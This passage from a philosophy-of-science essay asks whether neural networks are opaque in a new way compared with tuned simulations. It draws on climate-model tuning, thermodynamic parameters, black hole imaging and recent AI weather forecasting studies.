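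They compare training with natural systems, but it seems even closer to simulated ones. Meteorologists cannot measure the real atmosphere exactly, so when a forecast fails, they may not know whether the equations or the measurements were wrong. Researchers who train a network have the exact rule, data and starting weights. People who simulate a storm also have the exact equations and starting conditions, and they may be just as unable to predict the result without running the simulation. Stein and Raidl call the missing ability pragmatic understanding, which means anticipating the main consequences without an exact calculation and using this to control the outcome. If that is what people lack, training shares the problem of how-opacity with simulation.

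Stein and Raidl go further and say that this opacity is not due to cognitive limits. That seems too strong, because the demon could control training by trying every set of starting weights and keeping the best one.

Training's sensitivity to data fits the comparison with simulation less well. A warmer sea may strengthen a simulated hurricane, but it does not change the equations for air. In training, the data shape the function that the finished network computes, and a network insensitive to its data could not learn. The data are therefore both a condition of the process and the source of what the network learns. Stein and Raidl do not try to explain why what it learns is hard to know, so their argument supports the degree view only for how-opacity.

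### A known procedure with an unknown product

In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey take almost the opposite view of training from Stein and Raidl. They hold that training is transparent, because people know what the procedure does and can see how the code carries it out, and that only the trained network is opaque. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because one can know a rule completely and still be unable to foresee what it will produce, as in the Game of Life.

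Duede and Davey contrast trained networks with the computer proof of the Four Colour Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 with a program that, as Duede and Davey describe it, checked 1,834 basic maps in over a month of computing time. No human can go through all the steps. But Appel and Haken could in principle say at any moment which map the program was checking and how, because it checked each map as they would have.

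Duede and Davey then imagine a network trained to tell which maps need only four colours. It has never made a mistake, and in about a minute it classifies all 1,834 maps as four-colourable. Its users might know which map it is processing but not how it classifies the map. Its long record of success gives them good evidence for the theorem, but according to Duede and Davey, the users cannot regard the network as having done their mathematical reasoning for them, as Appel and Haken's program did.

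This example is awkward for the degree view. Both programs follow fixed rules, and the more opaque one finishes far sooner, so the length of the calculation cannot explain the difference in opacity. The network's users lack an account of what its steps are for. A defender of the degree view could reply that training provides one, since each weight has its value because that value helped to reduce the error. But this account is the same for every weight, and it does not explain how the network tells colourable maps from uncolourable ones.

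### Would the demon know what the result represents?

Supporters of the new-kind view can therefore accept that the demon could retrace every step of training, but they deny that doing so would reveal what the trained network represents. According to Duede, opacity prevents researchers from judging directly whether a network's hidden parts relate to the target, so they need other evidence.

Boge and Grünke agree that executing a program is different from understanding it, but they think a complete record would give the demon an excellent basis for understanding. The demon would know which function the network computes, because it could try every input. It could also remove any quantity from the data and retrain the network, as Chang and colleagues did with the particle mass. It might work through every formula up to a certain length until it found one that matches the information the network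 depends on. But it would not know that the formula gives the mass of a particle unless it knew some physics.

New discoveries make the problem harder. When physicists train a network on simulated collisions, they know which hypothesis the "signal" events come from. If the network later picks out something unexpected in data from a new collider, there may be no known hypothesis to connect it with. Boge and Grünke suspect that even the demon might be unable to identify the physical mechanism in such cases, because they see no algorithm that leads to it from the network's output. They allow in a footnote that a creature able to think of every possible explanation could identify it.

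But the demon would have similar trouble with the spring program if the variable names and comments were removed. It would see the program multiply one number by −4 and another by −0.5 and add the results. It could calculate every possible motion, but it couldn't tell whether the program was about a spring or a chemical, since the same equation describes both. The demon test therefore doesn't separate simulations from networks. The difference is that the modeller can tell the demon what the simulation's numbers stand for, and nobody can do this for the network's weights.

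Boge and Grünke also write in their conclusion that people can ask a human scientist, but not a machine, which ideas led to a discovery. Language models can now answer questions about their work, but a network that only sorts particle collisions cannot.

### A fitted function with something like concepts

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) takes a position between the two views. He agrees with the degree view that a network is only a function with adjustable numbers and that training only fits those numbers to data. But he thinks complexity can make a difference. A human body is, chemically, just a hugely complex molecule, yet it can do things that simpler molecules cannot.

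In his view, complexity lets networks develop functional concept proxies. He understands a concept as a fairly stable mental representation that its owner can revise and combine with others, and that explains abilities such as recognising things. A functional concept proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in a certain set of tasks but fails to do so in at least one task outside that set.

Part of Boge's evidence comes from David Bau and colleagues' study of a network that generates pictures. When they switched off units they had matched with trees, the network's pictures had fewer trees. In these tasks, the units did what a concept of a tree would do. But other units put greyish-violet smudges into the pictures, including those of bedrooms. Boge doubts that a network has the concept of a bed if it treats smudges as just as typical of a bedroom as beds are. He concludes that the network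 has learned correlations between patterns of pixels.

In an example very close to the spring network, Raban Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict the position of a damped pendulum from its earlier positions, and made all the information pass through three units. After training, one unit tracked the damping and another the spring constant, while the third was hardly active. Nobody had given the network either quantity. The researchers could identify both because they already knew which quantities to compare the units with.

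According to Boge, simpler fitted functions do not develop proxies. A computer can fit a bell curve to data, but the curve's form is fixed, whereas a large enough network can fit almost any relation between inputs and outputs. Boge grants that a statistical model with a term for socio-economic status presumably has a proxy for it, but only because researchers put it in by hand. By the same reasoning, the friction term in the spring program is a hand-made proxy for friction. Networks develop their own proxies, which come without labels, so a difference in complexity can lead to a difference in what people don't know.

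Boge's notion of a proxy is very permissive, because it lets researchers attribute one to a network based on its performance, even if they cannot find the part that acts as the proxy. "The network has a proxy for mass" might then mean little more than "the network does worse without information about mass", which Boge could already say in 2022 without proxies. The studies of pictures and pendulums are stronger evidence, because the researchers identified particular units.

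Boge uses proxies to explain how the "Actually Smart Hans" problem could arise. If a network developed a proxy for a useful feature that scientists have no concept for, they could not explain the network's success or build a theory on that feature. Physicists took a long time to develop concepts such as spin and entanglement, and if one of SciNet's units tracked something equally unfamiliar, nobody would know what to compare it with. Boge thinks proxies make the problem worse than real concepts would, because a network with real concepts could probably explain them to people. He doubted the language models of 2022 could do this, since their explanations were sometimes nonsense.

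Boge does not claim that the problem must occur. Researchers could name trees, particle masses and damping, so these examples are better evidence that proxies exist than that any stand for unknown features. To support the second claim, he relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In a well-known case, noise too faint for people to notice made a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks are easily misled because they use patterns that are fragile but do hold across the data. If so, networks already depend on regularities that people cannot see. That does not show that any of these regularities calls for a new scientific concept, and Boge has no example of one that does.

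## Do simulation modellers always know what their model contains?

Boge claims that simulations have no counterpart to what-opacity, which assumes that modellers know what their programs contain. In the spring program they do, because every number stood for something before the first run. But in many scientific simulations, modellers set some numbers by trial and error, adjust one part of a program to make up for errors in another, and sometimes add assumptions they know to be false. If this leaves them unable to say what their own model contains, trained networks are less unusual than Boge thinks.

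### Parameters that keep their names and lose their meaning

In *Boon and Bane* (2017), Hasse and Lenhard examine adjustable parameters, which modellers fit to observations because theory does not supply their values. They deliberately chose their examples from thermodynamics, a field with strong theory. If adjustable parameters are important there, they should be even more important where theory is weak.

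Their main example is the van der Waals equation of 1873. It relates the pressure p of a gas or liquid to its temperature T and its molar volume v, the space that a standard number of molecules takes up:

p = R·T/(v − b) − a/v²

R is the same for all substances. The parameter a stands for the attraction between molecules, and b for the repulsion that stops them from occupying the same space. Theory supplies the form of the equation, but researchers have to fit a and b for each substance.

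The values they get depend on the data they use. For example, the gas and liquid forms of carbon dioxide become indistinguishable at a critical point, where the temperature is 304 kelvin, the pressure is 7.38 megapascals and the molar volume is about 94 cubic centimetres. The equation implies two formulas for b at this point:

b = R·T/(8p)

b = v/3

Calculating b from the critical temperature and pressure gives 43 cubic centimetres, while calculating it from the critical volume gives 31. If b accurately measured the space that molecules make unavailable to one another, the two values would agree. Hasse and Lenhard accept that b is related to repulsion, but warn against treating its fitted value as information about how strong the repulsion is.

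Some parameters lose their physical meaning. One class of models represents a liquid mixture as particles at fixed positions on a lattice, as in a crystal, and assigns an energy to each pair of neighbours. In a model of a real crystal, researchers could hope to compare these energies with independent data. But the molecules of a liquid keep moving and changing neighbours, so the values that researchers fit to liquids have no physical meaning. Researchers still call these values interaction energies, so a parameter's familiar name doesn't show that a program's users know what the number represents.

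Fitting can also hide mistakes. To apply an equation like van der Waals's to a mixture, researchers need rules for combining the parameters of the pure substances. A sensible rule should give the same result whether they treat a pure substance as one component or as a mixture of two identical components. Hasse and Lenhard report that some rules fail this test but still work well in practice after fitting. Someone who judged such a model only by its predictions would not notice the contradiction.

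### Tuning a climate model

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells often around 100 kilometres across. Most clouds are much smaller, so modellers replace them with simplified formulas for their average effect in a cell, a method called parametrisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considerations from outside mathematics and theory may determine the numbers in such formulas.

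One of these numbers is the rate at which cloud water turns into rain. If modellers raise it, the simulated clouds lose water sooner, become thinner and reflect less sunlight. Measurements of individual clouds do not determine the right value, because the number represents an average across a whole cell. Modellers can therefore adjust it until the simulated Earth reflects about as much sunlight as the real one.

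A much simplified calculation shows how two settings can fit the same record. The Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre and reflects about 30 percent of it. Suppose clouds account for 21 of those 30 percentage points, and this share equals the cloud cover multiplied by the clouds' reflectivity.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud cover | 60% | 70% |
| Reflectivity of the clouds | 35% | 30% |
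| Sunlight reflected by clouds | 21% | 21% |
| Sunlight absorbed by the Earth (watts per square metre) | 238 | 238 |
| The same, if cloud cover falls by 2 percentage points | 240.4 | 240.0 |

Suppose model A is right and model B produces too many clouds. B's modellers have made cloud water turn into rain faster, which dims the clouds just enough to hide the error. The two models produce the same results for the present climate but different results for a climate with fewer clouds.

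Satellite measurements of cloud cover would expose model B. But real models have many more parameters, and there may not be a measurement to test every possible trade-off. *When to Make Mountains out of Molehills*, a study of how researchers calibrate models of the Earth and the environment, calls such models "equifinal" when several combinations of parameters perform equally well. It adds that which parameter values come out best also depends on how researchers measure a model's errors.

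The developers of model B know that their parameter concerns rain. They may not know that its value also makes up for an error in cloud cover, and they could not learn this from the program.

### Why nobody can say which part deserves the credit

Suppose the makers of model B improve their cloud formula so that it gives the correct cloud cover of 60 percent, but don't change the rain parameter. Clouds now reflect only 18 percent of the sunlight, and the simulated Earth absorbs 248 watts per square metre, ten more than before. The cloud formula is better, but the model as a whole is worse. The modellers might reject the new formula, change the rain parameter again, or adjust something else, such as the brightness of sea ice.

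After decades of such decisions, the parts of a climate model depend on one another in ways that nobody planned. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg called this entrenchment in 2010. They argued that modellers often cannot trace the whole model's success or failure to a particular component, because each component's contribution depends on how its makers fitted it to the others.

In a later paper, *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, Lenhard (2016) argues that complex simulations tend to lose their division into separate parts for systematic reasons. He blames parametrisation, tuning and kludging (adding a fix because it works, without a principled reason). Modellers cannot entirely avoid these techniques, and he says they make it hard or even impossible to assess how a model's mathematical structure relates to its behaviour.

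In 2018, Winsberg defined opacity in terms of this problem. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* quotes him as saying that climate models are to some degree opaque because the people who make and use them do not always fully understand which features account for their successes and failures. Humphreys had traced opacity to steps that nobody can inspect. Winsberg's definition does not mention steps, so a short program could be opaque in his sense and a very long one transparent.

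Winsberg's definition is very close to Boge's what-opacity, though Winsberg means features of the model, such as its treatment of clouds, while Boge means features of the data. Boge could add that climate modellers at least have a list of candidate features, since they wrote the components themselves. But model B reflects the right amount of sunlight because two errors cancel. No line of the program describes this cancellation and nobody intended it, yet the model's success depends on it. It therefore seems too strong to say that simulations have no counterpart to what-opacity.

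### A false assumption that everyone knew about

Assumptions that modellers know to be unphysical pose a different threat. In the 1950s, the meteorologist Norman Phillips simulated atmospheric circulation. The results looked realistic for a few simulated weeks, but then the calculation became unstable and the weather patterns broke up.

The fault lay in the grid, which cannot represent very short waves. When simulated winds interact, they generate such waves, which appear on the grid as longer ones. For example, if there are eight grid points around a circle, a wave with six crests can have the same values at those points as a wave with two. Energy then shows up at the wrong wavelengths and can keep growing.

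Akio Arakawa later found a way to prevent this. His method, now known as the Arakawa operator, keeps the total kinetic energy constant in the calculation. An ideal fluid without friction would also conserve kinetic energy, but the real atmosphere loses some as heat. An assumption that is false of the atmosphere therefore helped make the simulation stable.

This shows that a simulation's content need not describe anything accurately, but meteorologists still knew what they had assumed and why. Modellers who use artificial viscosity, another technique that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, likewise know that they are treating a fluid as much thicker than it is, and why.

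Such devices, however, make it harder to tell why a simulation succeeds. If modellers choose equations partly to cancel errors from the grid, they can no longer cleanly separate validation, which checks whether the equations suit the target, from verification, which checks whether the program solves them accurately. The Encyclopedia illustrates this with the Arakawa operator, following Winsberg's argument that modellers often succeed by adjusting the model and the method of calculation together. They know each ingredient, but they may not know how much of the result comes from the physics and how much from the adjustment.

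### A million lines of fairly transparent code

Large simulations with many fitted parts don't have to end up like this. In *Computer Simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon*, Boge and Grünke also ask how well physicists understand the roughly million lines of simulation code behind the ATLAS experiment. One part of the code simulates the collision. Two constituents of the protons, such as quarks, hit each other, the products radiate more particles, these combine into composite particles, and the unstable ones decay. Another part follows the surviving particles through the detector.

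Theory covers only part of a particle physics simulation. Physicists cannot use their standard approximations at the low energies where quarks combine, so they choose among several models with free parameters. Some models of the detector are functions fitted to measurements, because nobody knows the exact composition and purity of the detector material. Boge and Grünke concede that it is hard to see how anyone could tell what a particular combination of these choices will do, and that the documentation is often sloppy.

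They still conclude that physicists achieve a fair amount of transparency. The roughly 250,000 lines of code written specifically for ATLAS simulations came with about 70,000 lines of commentary. The collaboration also tested the components separately and together. One testing system ran for several hours every day on computers at University College London, and another checked new versions of the code overnight.

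Physicists also understood many of the relations between the parts before they wrote the code. For example, a collision can produce three jets of particles. The program might calculate all three as products of the initial impact, or calculate two and let one of them radiate the third. If it used both methods, it would count some collisions twice. Physicists foresaw this overlap and added a procedure that rejects some events so that the program counts each configuration only once. This adjustment between two components has a known purpose, unlike the rain parameter in model B.

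Boge and Grünke reach their favourable verdict partly because they count a detail as relevant only if it helps to justify the result or explain how the program gets from input to output, and most individual lines of code do neither. This criterion seems reasonable, but software tests mainly establish that a program does what its makers intended. They cannot give a physical meaning to a formula that someone chose only because it fitted the measurements. The ATLAS case is therefore better evidence that people can understand how the parts of a huge simulation work together than that they understand what each fitted part contains.

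Particle physics may also be an unusually favourable case. Boge and Grünke suggest two reasons why climate science might not achieve the same transparency. Climate scientists mostly have to observe whatever happens, rather than control their experiments as particle physicists can. Their models also start from quite diverse assumptions, whereas particle physics has a single well-established theory at its core.

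### The black hole that no model fits

Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, is much harder to model. Researchers use Einstein's theory of gravity and the physics of electrically conducting fluids to simulate how hot, magnetised gas moves around it. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Juliusz Doboszewski and Jamee Elder argue that these simulations are opaque in Winsberg's sense.

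Their evidence comes from the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, which combines radio telescopes around the world and published the first image of Sagittarius A* in 2022. The collaboration drew up eleven requirements for a good model. Five came from its own radio data and covered features such as the size of the source and the shape of the bright ring. Four came from other observations, including the source's size at a lower radio frequency. The remaining two concerned how much the source varies over time.

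In all the standard models, the gas started as a magnetised ring that rotated around the same axis as the black hole, in the same or the opposite direction. None met all eleven requirements. Two met the nine that do not concern variability, whichever simulation software the researchers used. The collaboration then tried other assumptions, such as a tilted disc of gas or gas supplied by the winds of nearby stars. Six exploratory models met all eleven requirements at first, but each failed at least one when the researchers ran the simulations for longer.

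A model can fail without being opaque, since modellers might know exactly what is wrong with it. Doboszewski and Elder base their verdict on the collaboration's inability to locate the fault. The collaboration listed several possibilities: the models may leave out some physics, the researchers may have measured or applied one of the requirements incorrectly, or the simulations may predict one of the quantities badly for numerical reasons. Researchers also use the simulations to infer the properties of Sagittarius A*, and then compare the simulations with those properties, so they are testing both at once. By contrast, for M87*, the other black hole the telescope has imaged, they can identify a clear class of models that reproduce their observations.

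Part of this ignorance has little to do with the content of the simulations. If someone measured the variability incorrectly, the fault is in the data. Scientists in every field face this kind of uncertainty when a prediction fails and several assumptions could be to blame. But the collaboration also could not say how its assumptions about the gas and the electrons affected the models' success, which is ignorance about the models themselves. This analysis used no machine learning, so neural networks cannot be the source of the problem.

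This case still differs from that of a successful network. The researchers can name effects their models may be missing, including the cooling of electrons, the viscosity of the gas and slowly changing structures too extended for the telescope to detect. If such effects together reduced the simulated variability by about 30 percent, many models would fit. The missing effect may be one nobody has thought of, but then it is missing from the program too. A network that sorts particle collisions well must already depend on whatever makes it succeed, even if its users can't name what that is.

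### What does "in principle" mean here?

Boge knows about entrenchment and the Arakawa operator, but he thinks modellers can in principle repair such defects by tracing how the parts of the model are related, improving its assumptions and using calculation methods that distort the equations less. When these repairs work well enough, he says, modellers can draw explanations directly from the simulation.

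If "in principle" means with unlimited time and computing power, the reply does little to distinguish simulations from networks, because Laplace's demon could also find out which information a network depends on. If it means that people could find this out with a realistic amount of effort, repairability is a matter of degree, and the reply holds for some simulations but not others. Physicists have largely done it for ATLAS, Lenhard doubts that anyone can do it for the most entangled models, and the problem is still open for Sagittarius A*.

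But the repairs differ, and the difference seems to be one of kind. The makers of model B know which process their rain parameter is supposed to describe, so they can compare it with observations of real clouds. With faster computers, they can also use smaller cells and calculate large clouds directly, which removes the need for some of the fitted formulas. A weight in a network has no intended meaning to compare it with, and a faster computer would not help anyone find out what it stands for.

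Boge's reply applies to individual parameters, however, not to whole simulations. Nobody could correct the interaction energies in a lattice model of a liquid by measuring them more carefully, because a liquid has no lattice. Researchers could only replace the model with a better one. They could also replace a neural network with a simulation, but that would not show that the network had been transparent in principle. Many simulations contain some fitted parameters that have a meaning apart from the fit and others that don't, so Boge's reply defends each simulation only to the extent that its parameters are of the first kind.

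### Older models between the two

Hasse and Lenhard describe a "continuous transition" from physical models to correlations, meaning formulas that reproduce data with little or no help from physical theory. A model's place on this scale depends on how much it relies on adjustable parameters and on whether those parameters have a physical interpretation. They place neural networks near the correlation end, because fitting determines almost all of a network's behaviour.

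| Fitted number | Meaning before the fit | How to check the fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Friction in the spring program | Friction | Measure the friction |
| Rain rate in a climate model | Average rain formation in a cell | Compare roughly with real clouds |
| b in the van der Waals equation | Repulsion between molecules | No accurate independent check |
| Width of a bell curve | Spread of the data | Calculate the spread directly |
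| Weight in a generic network | None | None |

The van der Waals equation has itself become more empirical. Researchers soon found that it fit the data better if they let the parameter a vary with temperature, and they chose formulas for this variation on purely empirical grounds. The equation now has more than 400 variants, and modern equations of the same general type may have 30 or more adjustable parameters. Hasse and Lenhard suggest that a physical model should never need more adjustable parameters than a purely mathematical formula that fits equally well. If it does, the physics in it is probably not helping.

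Numbers can also gain meaning. Another equation for gases corrects the ideal gas law with a series of terms:

p·v/(R·T) = 1 + B/v + C/v² + …

One can introduce B and C simply as coefficients of a mathematical series. Statistical mechanics later showed that B depends on the forces between pairs of molecules, and for a long time B was the most important source of data on those forces. The whole numbers in the Rydberg formula likewise gained a physical meaning only with Bohr's model of the atom. So a network's parameters could still turn out to have a meaning, even though nobody assigned them one.

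These older models are a clear precedent for a lack of content, as Boge accepts, but a weaker one for not knowing what a model has captured. Even an equation with 30 meaningless parameters needs only two inputs, such as temperature and molar volume, so a researcher can plot all its predictions as a single surface. The same is true of the small spring network, but nobody can draw such a plot for a network with 21 inputs. Opacity about what a model has captured therefore seems to require both parameters without an independent meaning and more inputs than a person can survey. Both conditions come in degrees. A heavily tuned climate model partly meets them, since some of its numbers have lost their original meaning and it has far too many inputs to survey. It remains distinctive because its makers can still say which temperatures, winds and clouds the rest of the program represents.

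## What do cases that mix simulation and learning show?

A heavily tuned climate model contains some numbers that resemble a network's weights, but it is still a simulation. Researchers also deliberately combine equations with trained networks, and they can use these mixed systems to test whether there is a boundary between simulation and learning. If the new-kind view is right, a new opacity should appear wherever training has determined the content. If the degree view is right, the mixed systems should be opaque in the familiar way, and it should matter little which parts people wrote.

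Weather allows the closest comparison, because simulations and networks predict the same quantities for the same places, and forecasters can check both within days.

### A network that solves a known equation

Researchers train a physics-informed network to satisfy an equation they already know. For the spring, such a network takes a time and gives the position x at that time. The computer can calculate the velocity v and the acceleration a exactly from the network's formula. The spring's equation requires that

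a + 0.5v + 4x = 0

so any other value on the left measures how badly the network violates it. The loss is the average square of this mismatch at many chosen times, plus a penalty if the mass does not start at 1 metre with zero velocity. Suppose that early in training the network gives x = 0.90, v = −0.80 and a = −2.50 at 0.3 seconds. The mismatch is −2.50 − 0.40 + 3.60 = 0.70, and its square is 0.49. Training adjusts the weights to reduce such squares, and it needs no recording of a spring. The hidden units have to follow a smooth rule, because the "max" rule produces a graph made of straight pieces, on which the acceleration is zero almost everywhere.

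People wrote the equation and the starting conditions, and training set the weights. The two views predict nearly the same thing here. Nobody assigned the weights a meaning, and it may be unclear how the network gets from 0.3 seconds to 0.834 metres. But there is hardly any what-opacity, since the equation specifies in advance what the network should capture. Researchers can also check the result without interpreting the weights. If the spring network starts correctly and its mismatch never exceeds 0.01 metres per second squared, its position is never wrong by more than about 0.013 metres. Such guarantees are much harder to get for weather equations, where small errors grow quickly.

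Researchers can also treat the friction as unknown and estimate it, along with the network's weights, by training on a few measured positions. Of the numbers in the resulting file, only the friction had a meaning before training. The view that deep learning creates a new kind of opacity would therefore be too broad if it applied to every trained network, because Boge's argument requires features that nobody specified.

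### A network that imitates a simulation

An emulator is a network trained to reproduce the output of a simulation. Emulators run much faster than the simulations, so climate scientists use them to test parameter settings, fill in scenarios and produce larger sets of runs. People wrote the simulation, but training determines which of its regularities the emulator reproduces. On the degree view, an emulator is just a simulation with an extra approximation error that researchers can measure. On the new-kind view, researchers may know every line of the simulation's code and still not know what the emulator's output depends on.

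The degree view gets some support from practice. In *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin (2026) attributes much of emulators' success to researchers' ability to compare them directly with the original model. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) reports an encouraging test of ocean emulators. The test used runs of the climate model CESM2 for the pre-industrial climate and for the mid-Holocene, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently over the seasons. Given mid-Holocene conditions that they had not seen, the emulators recovered complex temperature changes in the upper 1,000 metres of several ocean regions. The researchers deliberately chose a mild test, though, in which the average climate changes much less than under future warming.

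Climate emulators are less reliable when the change is larger. Many learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based model. In a project to compare such emulators, researchers tested them with the whole ocean surface 2 or 4 degrees warmer. Nobody has observed such warming, but physics-based models give a range of plausible responses. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), the project's plan, warned that large errors or instability were likely unless a network's architecture prevented them. According to Gavin, the emulators' responses were "very diverse and mostly unreliable", although they work well on the short forecasts they were designed for.

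Gavin's explanation is that emulators learn correlations that may not persist. In the ERA5 record, each day's weather usually resembles the previous day's, so an emulator can do well by changing little. If the ocean suddenly becomes warmer, the emulator's atmosphere stays close to its previous state, whereas the atmosphere in a physics-based model would warm. Early results suggest that training on sudden, almost random changes in ocean temperature might help an emulator distinguish causes from correlations.

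A related case is even closer to what-opacity. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) examines the ACE2 emulators. Those given carbon dioxide concentration as an input appear to rely on its steady rise more than on sea temperature. A physics-based atmosphere model warms when the ocean warms, even if carbon dioxide stays at its pre-industrial level. The emulators could therefore reproduce the historical warming for the wrong reason. The researchers reduced the problem by hiding some variables during training and removing global averages.

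Carbon dioxide and sea temperature were both inputs, so the unknown was how much each mattered, as in Beisbart's sea-level example. But climate modellers can read in their code how clouds are supposed to act, while no such description exists of how the emulator uses carbon dioxide.

### A simulation with one learned component

NeuralGCM is an atmosphere model that combines simulation and learning. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) describes it as a core that solves the discretised equations of motion, plus a single neural network for everything too small for the grid to resolve, such as individual clouds. The version used in the paper has grid cells 2.8 degrees wide, or about 300 kilometres at the equator.

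The core is differentiable, meaning the computer can calculate how a small change in one of the network's weights would pass through the equations and alter the forecast. Training can therefore adjust the learned part to improve the whole model's forecasts, without separate measurements of what each cloud does. Researchers can even train the model directly on satellite observations of rain, according to the review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports that the model's forecasts have skill comparable or superior to those of purely physics-based and purely learned models.

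If the new-kind view is right, the new opacity should stay in the learned part, and the core should remain as transparent as any simulation. According to the degree view, the learned part is a very flexible version of the fitted cloud formulas that climate modellers have always used.

A hybrid version of the spring program shows that the division between the written and learned parts may not be clean. Suppose the modeller writes the spring's pull, −4x, and the crude stepping rule, but lets a network learn the rest of the acceleration from recordings of a real mass. When the real mass passes the middle at 1 metre per second, its velocity 0.1 seconds later is 0.932. The written part contributes nothing at the middle, because x is zero there. To match the real velocity, the learned part has to supply an acceleration of (0.932 − 1)/0.1 = −0.68. Friction accounts for only −0.50 of this. Most of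 the remaining −0.18 arises because the real spring starts to pull back as soon as the mass leaves the middle, which the crude rule ignores until the next step.

The modeller meant the learned part to represent only friction, but training also made it correct an error in the written part. Similarly, the network in a hybrid atmosphere model may correct for errors caused by the grid as well as represent clouds. This is the entrenchment that Lenhard and Winsberg found in climate models, so it favours the degree view. However, someone who knows the spring's equation can work out how much of the 0.68 is friction, whereas no one has a complete equation for the effects of clouds to compare with NeuralGCM's network.

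A learned component can also be readable. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* also discusses a version of the German atmosphere model ICON-A in which researchers used an algorithm to search for a formula, which people can read, instead of training a neural network. The learned formula improved the model, provided that the researchers adjusted it together with the existing formulas.

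Hybrid models have progressed more slowly than Gavin expected. Researchers struggle to connect old Fortran programs with neural networks written in Python, and learned components fail or produce nonsense more often than standard formulas do.

### Forecasting weather without equations of motion

A weather model that is entirely a neural network has the same form as the small network that predicts the spring's next position. FourCastNet, for example, takes 20 atmospheric variables across the globe and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding the prediction back in extends the forecast by another six hours. People chose the variables, the grid, the architecture and the loss, and training on ERA5 determined how the network turns one state of the atmosphere into the next.

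According to the degree view, forecasters can assess such a network the way they assess a simulation, by comparing its forecasts with the weather. On the new-kind view, they could make these comparisons for years without knowing whether the network relies on atmospheric dynamics or on regularities that fail in unusual conditions.

The main centres already rely on these networks. ECMWF has run AIFS, its own network, beside its physics-based system, the IFS, since 2025. When the ensemble version, which produces 51 varied forecasts at a time, became operational, ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20 percent over physics-based models. It upgraded AIFS and the IFS together on 12 May 2026, and its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) states that the aim is to combine the two approaches, not to replace the physics. In December 2026, *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) announced an experimental network that matches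 the skill of the IFS from two to six weeks ahead. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, also runs AI models operationally. According to its *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, NOAA's AI ensemble is skilful for a day longer than its physics-based ensemble, and a combination of the two does better than either.

Every AIFS forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current weather that the IFS helps to produce. ECMWF's 2026 upgrade made this analysis more accurate, but the old AIFS's forecasts got worse. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its errors in air temperature near the ground rose by up to 20 percent. The network had evidently come to depend on peculiarities of the old analysis. An improvement can also harm a tuned simulation, as when a better cloud formula makes a climate model worse overall. Climate modellers would look for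 the cause among the named processes in their program, whereas ECMWF restored the network's skill by training it further on the new analyses. A small loss remained in the Arctic, probably because the new training data included little winter sea ice.

### Record-breaking heat

Critics of weather networks have focused on extremes. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 in which a grid point broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month, which came to 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared three networks, two of them also in operational versions, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Most of the networks did better than HRES on ordinary temperatures, but HRES did better on records at nearly all forecast ranges. The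 networks predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that this comparison is unfair. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict an average. Suppose a city is equally likely to reach 30 or 40 degrees. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 35, so if the record is 38, the network does not forecast a record, even though there is a 50% chance of one. A single run of a simulation shows one possible course of the weather and will sometimes reach 40. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out a different bias by also selecting cases in which the forecast, rather than the weather, broke the record. That check doesn't answer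 the objection, because the networks were still predicting averages.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that express how likely each outcome is. They tested two Google networks, GenCast and FGN, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over all land areas in 2022. The middle column shows how much lower the squared error of the forecast probabilities was than the physics-based ensemble's, for record heat three days ahead. The last column shows the share of records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, for forecasts made up to five days ahead.

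| Ensemble | Reduction in error | Records above every forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| FGN | 24% | 9–17% |

This is strong evidence that the earlier weakness was largely due to what the networks were trained to predict. NOAA's experience is consistent with this explanation. The first version of its single-forecast network made cyclone intensity forecasts worse, and the National Weather Service improved them with an upgrade that also replaced the squared-error loss.

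But local records are a limited test of how a network performs in new conditions. A temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Madrid, and training data from the whole globe include many hot days.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran a stricter test. They retrained FourCastNet after removing every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centre, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they also trained it on the full data and on a set missing the same number of samples, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms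 from 2018 to 2023.

The networks trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well but underestimated their strength somewhat. In forecasts by the networks trained without strong cyclones, the pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while in the real storms it fell below 970. When a forecast began with an already strong storm, these networks predicted that it would weaken. All three versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem.

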